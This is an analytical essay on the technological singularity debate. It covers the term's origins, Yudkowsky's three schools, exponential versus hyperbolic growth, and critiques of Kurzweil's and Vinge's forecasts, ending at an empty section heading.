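# The debate over the technological singularity in futurist writing

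## What "the singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes so fast, or so strange, that it transforms human life. In most accounts, computers become able to improve technology, including themselves, and within years invention moves too fast for humans to keep up. But people who argue over whether a singularity will come, or has already come, often mean different things by the word.

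The word comes from mathematics and physics. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Singularity* explains that an equation has a singularity where its graph runs off towards infinity and its results lose physical meaning. The familiar example is the centre of a black hole, where all the mass is theoretically squeezed into a vanishingly small volume and the calculated pull of gravity rises without limit. Futurists borrowed the runaway curve, the breakdown of the theory, or both.

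The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) found that people use "singularity" in several senses. Loosely, it refers to any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it refers to a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. *The Singularity* opens with the more moderate sense that Chalmers treated as central, in which machines more intelligent than humans create still more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn, so that machine intelligence grows rapidly. This process is usually called an intelligence explosion.

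### From an obituary to the AI companies

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technology is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who did early work on the theory of computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how accelerating technology and changes in the way people live seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form.

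Later writers often attribute this phrase to von Neumann, but the memoir does not establish that he said it. Ulam put quotation marks around the remark just before it, about humanity perhaps losing its present interest in science, but not around this one, so the phrase may be his own summary of their conversation. The sentence also does not mention thinking machines.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity, including machine design, and he coined "intelligence explosion" for what would follow. Much of the paper is about a theory of how the brain works, which Good thought a designer would need first. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that looks good now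 that the leading AI systems run on neural networks. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" with the idea of superintelligent machines. According to Chalmers, he introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article. Ten years later he wrote the essay that most later authors cite, for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, faster progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and he noted that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could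 come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a mass readership with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He emphasized long-term trends in technology, which he extrapolated to a singularity in 2045.

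For some time the singularity was mostly a subject for futurists, philosophers and novelists. Interest revived with the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and some of the people building them began applying the word to the present. In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". As Harsh Shivam recounts in *AI singularity explained* (2026), Altman described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI system improves the AI systems that make the next improvements, but added that no system was yet rewriting its own code entirely by itself. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk said on 22 July that we were in it. Three days later Altman dropped his earlier caution and said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," as ABC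 News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the year had brought convincing evidence of the beginning of the singularity.

These men did not all mean the same thing by "the singularity". ABC News took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself and that the resulting progress may be hard to control. In his speech, published in the newsletter *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) described a singularity as AI speeding up science and technology in general until people struggle to keep up, and he pointed to mathematics, drug discovery and automated laboratories. An AI company could greatly speed up its own research without speeding up progress in medicine or batteries, so evidence for the first claim is not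 enough to establish the second. The speakers also have an interest in the matter, as heads and founders of companies that sell AI. Clark acknowledged this by calling himself both a narrator of these events and an agent in them.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, objected that none of the executives had defined the term. *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (The Week, 2026) reports his objection and also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who doubted that anyone could know the moment of crossing. He compared it to falling into a black hole, where everything looks the same to the traveller after the point of no return as it did before. If he is right, the lack of any visible break in 2026 is little evidence for or against the singularity having begun, and the argument has to rest on things that people can measure.

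### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had complained of the same confusion nearly twenty years earlier. In a 2007 essay for the institute's blog, he sorted singularity writing into three schools, each with a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

Yudkowsky called the first accelerating change. Its core claim is that people tend to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive. He listed Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart in this group.

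The event horizon school, whose main advocate is Vinge, takes its name from the boundary around a black hole beyond which no signal returns. Its argument is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the present and be far stranger than a world with better gadgets. In the strong form of the thesis, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as clever as that mind.

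The core claim of the intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, is that intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce greater intelligence, each gain helps bring about the next. This loop does not strictly need AI, since people with computer links in their brains would probably design better links. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process produces minds vastly more powerful than ours before it reaches any physical limit.

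Yudkowsky pointed out that the three core claims support one another. A person can believe that technology accelerates and eventually yields minds better than ours, that those minds improve themselves, and that the result is very strange. The strong claims, however, tend to conflict. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. Predicting what happens after AI surpasses humans contradicts the strong event horizon thesis. The forecast also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion thesis, because designers who think at the speed of transistors would be unlikely to keep to a timetable set by human engineers.

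The other two conflict less. Anyone who says that machine intelligence will surge towards its physical limits has predicted something about the world beyond the horizon, so they can't also call that world "absolutely unpredictable". But a more moderate follower of Vinge could accept the surge and deny only that we can know what the new minds would want or do.

Evidence for one strong claim can therefore be evidence against another. If computing power stayed on its old trend line for decades after machines overtook human engineers, that would support the strong form of accelerating change and seriously weaken the case for the strong intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky supported one of the schools himself when he drew up this scheme, but the division has lasted. LessWrong, a discussion site where the intelligence explosion is the favoured reading, still uses it in its entry on the singularity.

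### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Yudkowsky disliked definitions that made no argument. One example came from the Extropians, an early movement of technological optimists, who defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. This makes the singularity the midpoint of a curve that levels off, while other writers have in mind a curve that never levels off. Three kinds of growth recur in the debate.

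Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth starts nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The table follows one quantity, such as a population or the speed of the best computer, along each curve. In every case it starts at 1 and reaches 2 after ten years.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling of 8) |
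|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 3.5 |
| 40 | 16 | −1 | 6.5 |
| 60 | 64 | −0.5 | 7.7 |

The exponential column follows the formula 2^(t/10), where t is the year, so it grows by about 7 per cent every year. It never reaches infinity, and no point on it differs in character from any other. A writer who forecasts a singularity from exponential growth therefore needs some separate event to mark the moment.

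The hyperbolic column follows 20/(20 − t). Its percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity itself, so when the quantity doubles, the rate doubles too. The first doubling takes ten years, the second takes five, and the third takes two and a half. The intervals approach a total of twenty years, so an unlimited number of doublings fit before year 20.

On the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls as the ceiling gets closer. The Extropians' singularity is the point where the yearly gain is largest, which is at half the ceiling, around year 23 in this example.

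For the first ten years, the three columns stay within about a tenth of one another. Real measurements are usually too noisy to show so small a gap, so someone with only those ten years of data could reasonably draw any of the three curves through them. Much of the later argument over trends in computing and AI is about how hard it is to tell such curves apart from early data.

The infinity in the hyperbolic column comes from the formula. In year 40 the same formula gives minus one, which is meaningless for a population or a computer. In a well-known case from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a growth equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, gives the equation as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), where N is the number of people and a is a constant. The best-fitting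 value of k was close to 1, which makes the growth hyperbolic, and the equation gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026.

*Time* magazine explained that von Foerster did not believe the date himself and was using the equation to draw attention to population growth. Yet the curve matched the actual population well for decades, and Willms found that the 1994 population was slightly above it. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, an online tutorial that lets readers adjust the model, population stopped following the curve around 2000 because the model does not assume finite resources. In *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even with unlimited food and land, a population cannot do much more than double in each generation, regardless of the growth the equation requires.

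Every physical process has some limit of this kind, whether in materials, energy or the time a step takes, and a hyperbolic formula leaves it out. The formula must therefore fail by the date on which it reaches infinity. That date is no guide to what will happen then, or to how far growth will go before it leaves the curve. Uncertainty about how far growth will go also weakens the sceptics' case. World population roughly doubled between 1960 and 2000 before it fell behind the formula. A process can stop far short of infinity and still change the world a great deal, which is why Chalmers thought the name "singularity" not altogether inappropriate for an explosion that never satisfies the mathematical definition.

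### Physical and spatial expansion

Most of this writing is about growth in intelligence or computing power. Physical expansion is growth in what people and machines can build and move, such as robot bodies, factories, mines and power stations. If automated factories and robots built more factories and robots, production might take off, which writers call an industrial explosion. Spatial expansion is growth by occupying more space, matter and energy, on Earth and then beyond it, up to the settlement of other planets and stars. Some critics think that singularity writers pass over both kinds of expansion. None of the three core claims mentions a factory or a spacecraft, and even a mind that could quickly design better machines would still need people or machines to mine the ore. In his essay, Vinge brought up space mainly as a difficulty for novelists, who could once set galactic empires in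 the far future but now found that even interplanetary ones lay beyond the singularity. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which the SF Encyclopedia describes, the singularity does remake the whole Solar System, but into a "Matrioshka Brain", a gigantic computer wrapped around the Sun. Defenders of the intelligence explosion have a partial answer about bodies. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote that their case did not assume early AIs would be easily "disembodied", so an objection to disembodied minds would not defeat it. That leaves open how quickly such an AI could get steel, electricity and rockets.

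## Kurzweil's forecast from accelerating trends

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 by extending a trend in the price of computing several decades into the future. He expects such trends to continue because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described evolution as a process in which each stage supplies better methods for the next, so the next goes faster. The first steps of life took billions of years. Major new kinds of animal later appeared within tens of millions of years, and our own species took only hundreds of thousands. Toolmaking then moved the process from genes to technology, where it sped up again. Kurzweil estimated that a major technical shift took tens of thousands of years in the Stone Age, a century or two around AD 1000, and a few years by 2000. The feedback is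 easiest to see in computing, where engineers use today's computers to design the next generation.

Investment creates another feedback loop, because when a technology delivers more for each dollar, people spend more on developing it and it improves faster. Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which he called double exponential growth. This is faster than ordinary exponential growth but remains finite, so his singularity is not a mathematical one. In his view, change would look like a rupture only to people who couldn't keep up, and he expected people to keep up by merging with their machines.

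Kurzweil accepted that any one technology runs into limits. He described its progress as an S-curve, or logistic growth. As the curve flattens, engineers look for a replacement, which starts its own S-curve. In the 1950s, for example, they shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and transistors took over. Many S-curves joined end to end can make one long exponential.

Kurzweil's argument depends mostly on this claim about succession. Feedback can explain why a technology improves quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready when the technology stalls. His evidence is that in computing a successor has been ready at least four times. In 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. The trend continued as he predicted, but nanotube computers did not arrive, and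 much of the later progress came from silicon chips that do many calculations at once.

His essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to V times spending, the result is double exponential growth. (The formula Kurzweil printed for this last step describes a slower curve, but his assumptions do imply double exponential growth.) The model does not account for discoveries becoming harder as the easy ones run out. It shows that acceleration is possible, but data are needed to determine whether it happens.

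### The price of a calculation

Kurzweil's main data are the speeds and prices of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each, he plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. This measure, price-performance, applies to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips, so he could track the trend from one technology to the next. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil extended the graph to 2008 and still called the growth "doubly exponential".

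Recent data confirm the growth that Kurzweil forecast, but not the acceleration. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling about every 21 months. Its 90 per cent confidence range is 36 to 66 per cent a year, or a doubling time of 16 to 27 months. Under the formula Kurzweil fitted to his twentieth-century data, the doubling time would fall below eleven months by 2025.

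According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times more. Over nine years that is 49 per cent a year, the same rate as in the shorter comparison. The higher prices matter when testing Kurzweil's curve, because speed alone overstates progress. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the rise in launch prices at 22.7 per cent a year between 2007 and 2025.

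Kurzweil's later figures agree with Epoch's more than with his earlier curve. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion in the latest entry on his graph. He explained in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* that the graph ends in 2023. Those numbers give 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 18 to 19 months. He nonetheless said in the radio interview that speed for the same money doubles every year.

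Kurzweil also called the graph "an absolutely straight line" on a logarithmic scale. Such a line is remarkably regular, but it shows ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. The 2001 graph curved upward, and Kurzweil remarked at the time on how surprising that was.

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. At the price he quoted in 2024, $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second, about 150 times less. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses round figures of 10^15 calculations per second and about $40,000 for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI. At that price, $1,000 buys 2.5 × 10^13 calculations per second, 800 times less than the forecast. Inflation since 2001 accounts for less than a factor of two in either gap.

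Kurzweil's forecast looks closer when the error is measured in years. His formula reached 1.35 × 10^14 in 2017, so by his own later figure the world was about six years behind schedule. He had pointed out that, with growth this fast, even a large error in the estimate of the brain moves the date by only a few years. But that holds only if the growth rate keeps rising. At 49 per cent a year, it would take until the mid-2030s to make up the missing factor of 150.

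Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that AI also improves through better software, which often brings large gains on top of those from better chips. A trend in chip prices can therefore understate how fast AI improves, though Kurzweil used the hardware trend to set his dates.

### How he reached 2029 and 2045

Since 1999, Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI for 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he arrived at 2045 for the singularity in his 2005 book. By the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. The machines built each year would then roughly match the combined capacity of all living human brains, which Kurzweil put at 10^26 calculations per second. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per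 second, and a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil judged that only the later milestone would transform human life profoundly enough to count as the singularity.

Kurzweil's hardware milestone for the 2040s is 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000, but the date is very sensitive to the growth rate. Starting from the price he quoted in 2024, computing per dollar would reach that level around 2092 if it grew by 49 per cent a year. The ends of Epoch's range give 2077 and 2112, and Kurzweil's own average since 1939 gives 2084. If the growth rate stays constant, the milestone slips by about forty years.

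That does not push the singularity itself back by forty years, because the milestone was somewhat arbitrary. AI Impacts found no reason to set the threshold at a billion times human capacity, or to think that matching all human brains every year would not already be profoundly disruptive. A smaller threshold would give a much earlier date.

The forecast for 2029 also depends on software. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that hardware as powerful as the brain was necessary but not sufficient, and he thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain's design. Brain scans were improving exponentially, so he expected an understanding of the brain to follow. AI Impacts objects that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so the argument does not show that the software would be ready in time. The chatbots of the 2020s came from training neural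 networks on huge amounts of text, without a blueprint of the brain. Kurzweil had listed training neural networks among the possible routes. Their success has made 2029 look far less eccentric than it did in 1999, but it does little to support his argument from brain scanning.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. Kurzweil told Science Friday that human-level AI would probably come before 2029, but that he saw no reason to change his prediction. He said that by 2045 people would connect their brains wirelessly to computers in the cloud, adding far more thinking capacity than their own neurons provide. But on the radio he put the computing needed for human-level performance at about a trillion calculations per second, one 20,000th of his 2001 estimate. He may have been speaking loosely. If he meant it, then at his average growth rate the hardware would have become affordable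 about 22 years earlier than under the old estimate, yet he kept the 2029 forecast, so he can't have simply read the date off the graph.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to technology as a whole. He wrote in 2001 that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring around 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

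If the rate of progress in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year and doubles every decade, the rate after t years is 2^(t/10), which reaches 1,024 by 2100. The total progress over the century is the area under this curve, which is (10 ÷ ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) = 14.43 × 1,023, or about 14,800 years.

Either of two simple changes brings that total to about 20,000. Counting every year of a decade at the rate reached in its last year gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), which is 20,460. Shortening the doubling time from 10 years to 9.5 gives about 20,200, and Kurzweil did say that the acceleration was itself speeding up. For a doubling time of T years, the total is (T ÷ ln 2) × (2^(100/T) − 1).

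| Doubling time of the rate of progress | Progress in the 21st century, in years at the rate of 2000 |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 7,600,000 |
| 8 years | 66,800 |
| 9.5 years | 20,200 |
| 10 years | 14,800 |
| 12 years | 5,600 |
| 15 years | 2,200 |
| 20 years | 890 |
| No acceleration | 100 |

Small changes in the doubling time greatly change the forecast, and Kurzweil's own account of the past suggests a doubling time longer than ten years. If the rate had doubled every ten years before 2000 as well, the whole twentieth century would amount to only 14 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil put it at 25 years in the 2001 essay and at about 20 in his later article *Reinventing humanity*. Those figures imply average doubling times of nearly 18 years and 14 years. If those doubling times continued, the present century would bring about 1,300 or 2,900 years of progress. Even the lower number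 is thirteen times the progress of a century at the rate of 2000, but it is far less than the 20,000 years Kurzweil forecast.

A "year of progress" is also hard to define. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, technology in 2026 should be advancing six times as fast as in 2000, and the world should already have seen about 73 years of progress at the 2000 rate. No agreed measure exists that could confirm or refute this.

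### Are the milestones chosen to fit?

Kurzweil's argument that technology in general is accelerating relied on lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the first tools, printing and the computer. The gaps between them shrink towards the present. Critics, including Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with logistic curves, object that such milestones are chosen to fit the accelerating trend.

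The choice of events can make history appear to accelerate. Suppose someone picks one great event from about a million years ago, one from a hundred thousand years ago, one from ten thousand, and so on down to last year. Each gap will be a tenth as long as the one before it, whatever happened in between. A scholar in 1800 who made a list in the same way would have found that history was accelerating towards 1800. People know recent events in more detail and tend to divide them more finely, so even an honest list can be biased in this way.

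In his 2005 book, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of events from different sources, which together showed the same trend. This answers the charge that he picked the events himself, but the people who made the lists may all have shared a bias. This objection applies much less to the computing data, since anyone can look up what a machine cost and how fast it ran.

Modis also thought that a logistic curve fits real growth better than an exponential one. Kurzweil often wrote of a "knee" in the curve, after which growth becomes explosive. On an exponential curve, the knee's apparent position depends only on the scale of the graph. Modis argued that if the growth is really logistic, a quantity that has reached the apparent knee can grow only about another hundredfold.

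### Exponentials end

The historian Michael Bess tried to reduce the forecast to absurdity in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books. Kurzweil had written in *Reinventing humanity* that the world would match the progress of the whole twentieth century in the 14 years to 2014, and then do so again in seven. Bess kept halving the interval. After fifteen rounds, about 27 years from the start, the world would have to match all the technological change of the twentieth century in roughly eight hours.

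If equal amounts of progress take 14 years, then 7, then 3.5, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after 28 years. This goes further than Kurzweil's assumption that the rate of progress doubles every ten calendar years, which gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, with the fifteenth still taking eleven months. Even so, by 2100 the world would change as much every week as it did in the whole twentieth century. Kurzweil would not have found that absurd, because he had imagined scientists a million times more intelligent than ours, and a million times faster, who would make a century of progress in an hour. A reduction to absurdity can therefore persuade only people who doubt that such scientists are coming.

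Bess's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction was a better argument. The number of splitting atoms keeps doubling within microseconds, until the fuel runs out or the explosion blows it apart. He concluded that every real exponential process eventually exhausts or disrupts itself.

Kurzweil agreed that rabbits in a new habitat multiply only until food and space run short, but he held that technological evolution draws on resources with no comparable limit: the tools from its earlier stages and human ingenuity in changing markets. In 2010 he added that storing or processing a bit of information takes almost no matter or energy. Physics does set a final limit, but he thought it allowed intelligence to expand by a factor of trillions. In 2001 he wrote that we would not approach that limit in this century, but in 2010 he wrote that we would reach it late in the century.

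The reply shows that computing could keep improving for a long time, but not that it will keep its present pace. A shortage of money, electricity or good ideas can slow a trend long before it reaches physical limits. On the evidence so far, the price-performance of computing has kept growing exponentially through several changes of technology, which supports Kurzweil against anyone who expected the growth to end with Moore's law.

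### Computing is not all of technology

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the law of accelerating returns applied to "all of technology". By 2010 critics were asking why men's razors had not gone from four blades to eight if progress was exponential. Kurzweil replied that the law covers only information technologies, such as computing, communications and genome sequencing, and that razors are not yet an information technology.

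The narrower law is easier to defend, but it supports less of Kurzweil's forecast. A singularity in his sense would transform medicine, energy and manufacturing, where progress depends on much more than calculation. Kurzweil argues that other fields become information technologies once people can represent their problems on a computer. His favourite example is biology, and he told Science Friday that Moderna had used AI to find its Covid vaccine in two days. The vaccine then spent most of a year in human trials and preparation for manufacture, so even in this case only part of the work moved at the speed of computing.

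Kurzweil's forecast for longevity is easier to test. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. In a 2024 interview he said it was adding about four months a year and would reach a full year between 2029 and 2035. Solar power has done better. Kurzweil said in the same interview that solar cells had become 99.7 per cent cheaper since 1975, which is among the best records of any physical technology. Even so, their price halved only about every six years, while the price of computing halved every 18 or 19 months.

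### His record as a forecaster

Reviewing *The Singularity Is Nearer* for *The Spectator*, Honigmann described parts of the book as a victory lap over Kurzweil's earlier predictions. Several people have graded those predictions, and the results depend heavily on who graded them.

In a 2010 review, Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years. He justified the second category by saying that his predictions were for decades, not single years. He also read his wording generously, counting his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins.

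The science journalist John Rennie objected to this way of scoring in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum the same year. Many of the pocket devices now counted as successes were already on sale when Kurzweil forecast that computers would "disappear", so by that standard the forecast was already true when he made it. Rennie thought most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to prove wrong. He also reported that Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 predictions in the same book, rather than 147, and scored 102 of them as correct or essentially correct.

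In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies forecasts about AI, organized an independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* splits them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers marked on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, graded them separately and more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, whom he told to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals.

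| Predictions for | Graded by | Statements | Correct or mostly correct | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's row leaves out the 12 per cent of statements that he called partially correct, and the other rows leave out those that volunteers could not decide. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the graders divided the text differently. Kurzweil predicted in one statement that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and in another that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for the forecast even though its only bold part had failed.

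Even so, the independent scores are far below his own, and they are worse for 2019 than for 2009. All the graders agreed that five of the statements about 2019 were false, all of them about virtual reality or the sense of being physically present with someone far away. Armstrong considered the record for 2009 respectable, since a specific claim about the world ten years ahead is much harder to get right than a coin toss, but he thought Kurzweil's self-assessment very poor. Kurzweil's confidence came from the smooth trend in computing, and the gradings suggest that such a trend is little help in predicting which products people will have and when.

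Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 concerns what machines can do, so it may prove more accurate than his forecasts of what people would buy. Kurzweil says that experts who met at Stanford to discuss it thought, on average, that human-level AI would take a hundred years. Many people in the field now expect it within a few years of his date. He also has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will be able to pass as human by 2029, so others will also judge the result, unlike with his earlier forecasts.

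## Vinge's claim that the future becomes unpredictable

Kurzweil thinks people can predict the course of technology up to the singularity and some way past it. Vinge started from the same steady progress in computer hardware, but he thought such predictions would become useless once something more intelligent than a human was driving progress.

### From better hardware to superhuman minds

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four routes to such intelligence, and all except biological improvement of the brain depended largely on better hardware. Having several routes made him more confident, because if one failed, the others would still be open.

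Vinge thought that linking people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI. The human brain already works, so engineers could build on it without first finding out what a mind is. He saw ordinary computer tools as the start of this process, and guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

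To explain why progress would then keep accelerating, Vinge compared it with evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would break with the human past as sharply as humans broke with the animals. They could also work on designing better minds, and he saw no reason they would not produce more intelligent successors in less and less time. This is Good's 1965 argument with an analogy added. Vinge did not show by calculation that each round would take less time than the one before.

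Vinge's argument that nobody could model the result depends on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human mind but runs faster. People can imagine it fairly well as a clever person with a great deal of time. A "strongly superhuman" mind differs in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

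Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit a problem. People usually predict what others will do by assuming that each person is a separate individual who stays much the same from day to day. Vinge thought even our ideas of good and evil rest on that assumption. If it doesn't hold for such minds, experience with people is a poor guide to what they would do.

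### The wall that novelists met

Vinge found evidence for this in his own field, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to respect known science, have to work out in detail what a technology would do. He reported that by 1993 their careful extrapolations were leading to something unknowable in the near future, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Comic-book writers had told him they worried that they could no longer create spectacular effects if technology made every visible marvel commonplace.

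The writers' difficulty in imagining the future is weak evidence that it can't be forecast. A novel needs characters whom readers can follow, so a novelist may be unable to write a superhuman hero even when a forecaster could still say something useful. The writers had also taken up the idea of superhuman machines before they ran into this difficulty, so it does not show that such machines are coming.

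Science fiction writers wrote about the singularity despite this unpredictability. Broderick (2012) names Vinge, Michael Swanwick, Iain M. Banks and Charles Stross among the pioneers of such fiction. Vinge partly avoided the problem by inventing a galaxy with a "Slow Zone", where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, leaving human characters a role in the story.

### The dates in late 2026

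The thirty-year period in Vinge's forecast ended in March 2023. No machine could then outdo people at every kind of mental work, but he had forecast only that people would have the means to create one. A defender could argue that the large neural networks companies were then training on text were those means. Nobody can settle that until someone builds a superhuman machine by this method or the method fails.

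Vinge's other forecast is clearer. He named a definite period, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. About four years of that period remain. The executives who announced the singularity in 2026 described AI that helps to improve itself or speeds up science. In 2007 Vinge had set a higher standard, defining the event as the arrival of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", so the announcements do not fulfil his forecast even if they are accurate. Still, 2030 now looks like a reasonable guess, since many people in the field expect human-level AI around then.

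In 1993, Vinge wrote that if no singularity was coming, computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Instead, the computing power that a dollar buys has kept growing exponentially.

In 1998, replying to critics, Vinge proposed a different barrier, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It supposes that the best possible software improves only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same amount to what software can do, and very large projects would keep failing. He did not claim this was true, and admitted he had no measure of how effective software is.

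Vinge thought programmers' methods would be a clue to which outcome was more likely. He would bet on the barrier if they continued to specify exactly what a system does. If they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology, he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which engineers train on examples and whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. By Vinge's test, that favours a singularity, although he called the test speculation.

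### Futures without a singularity

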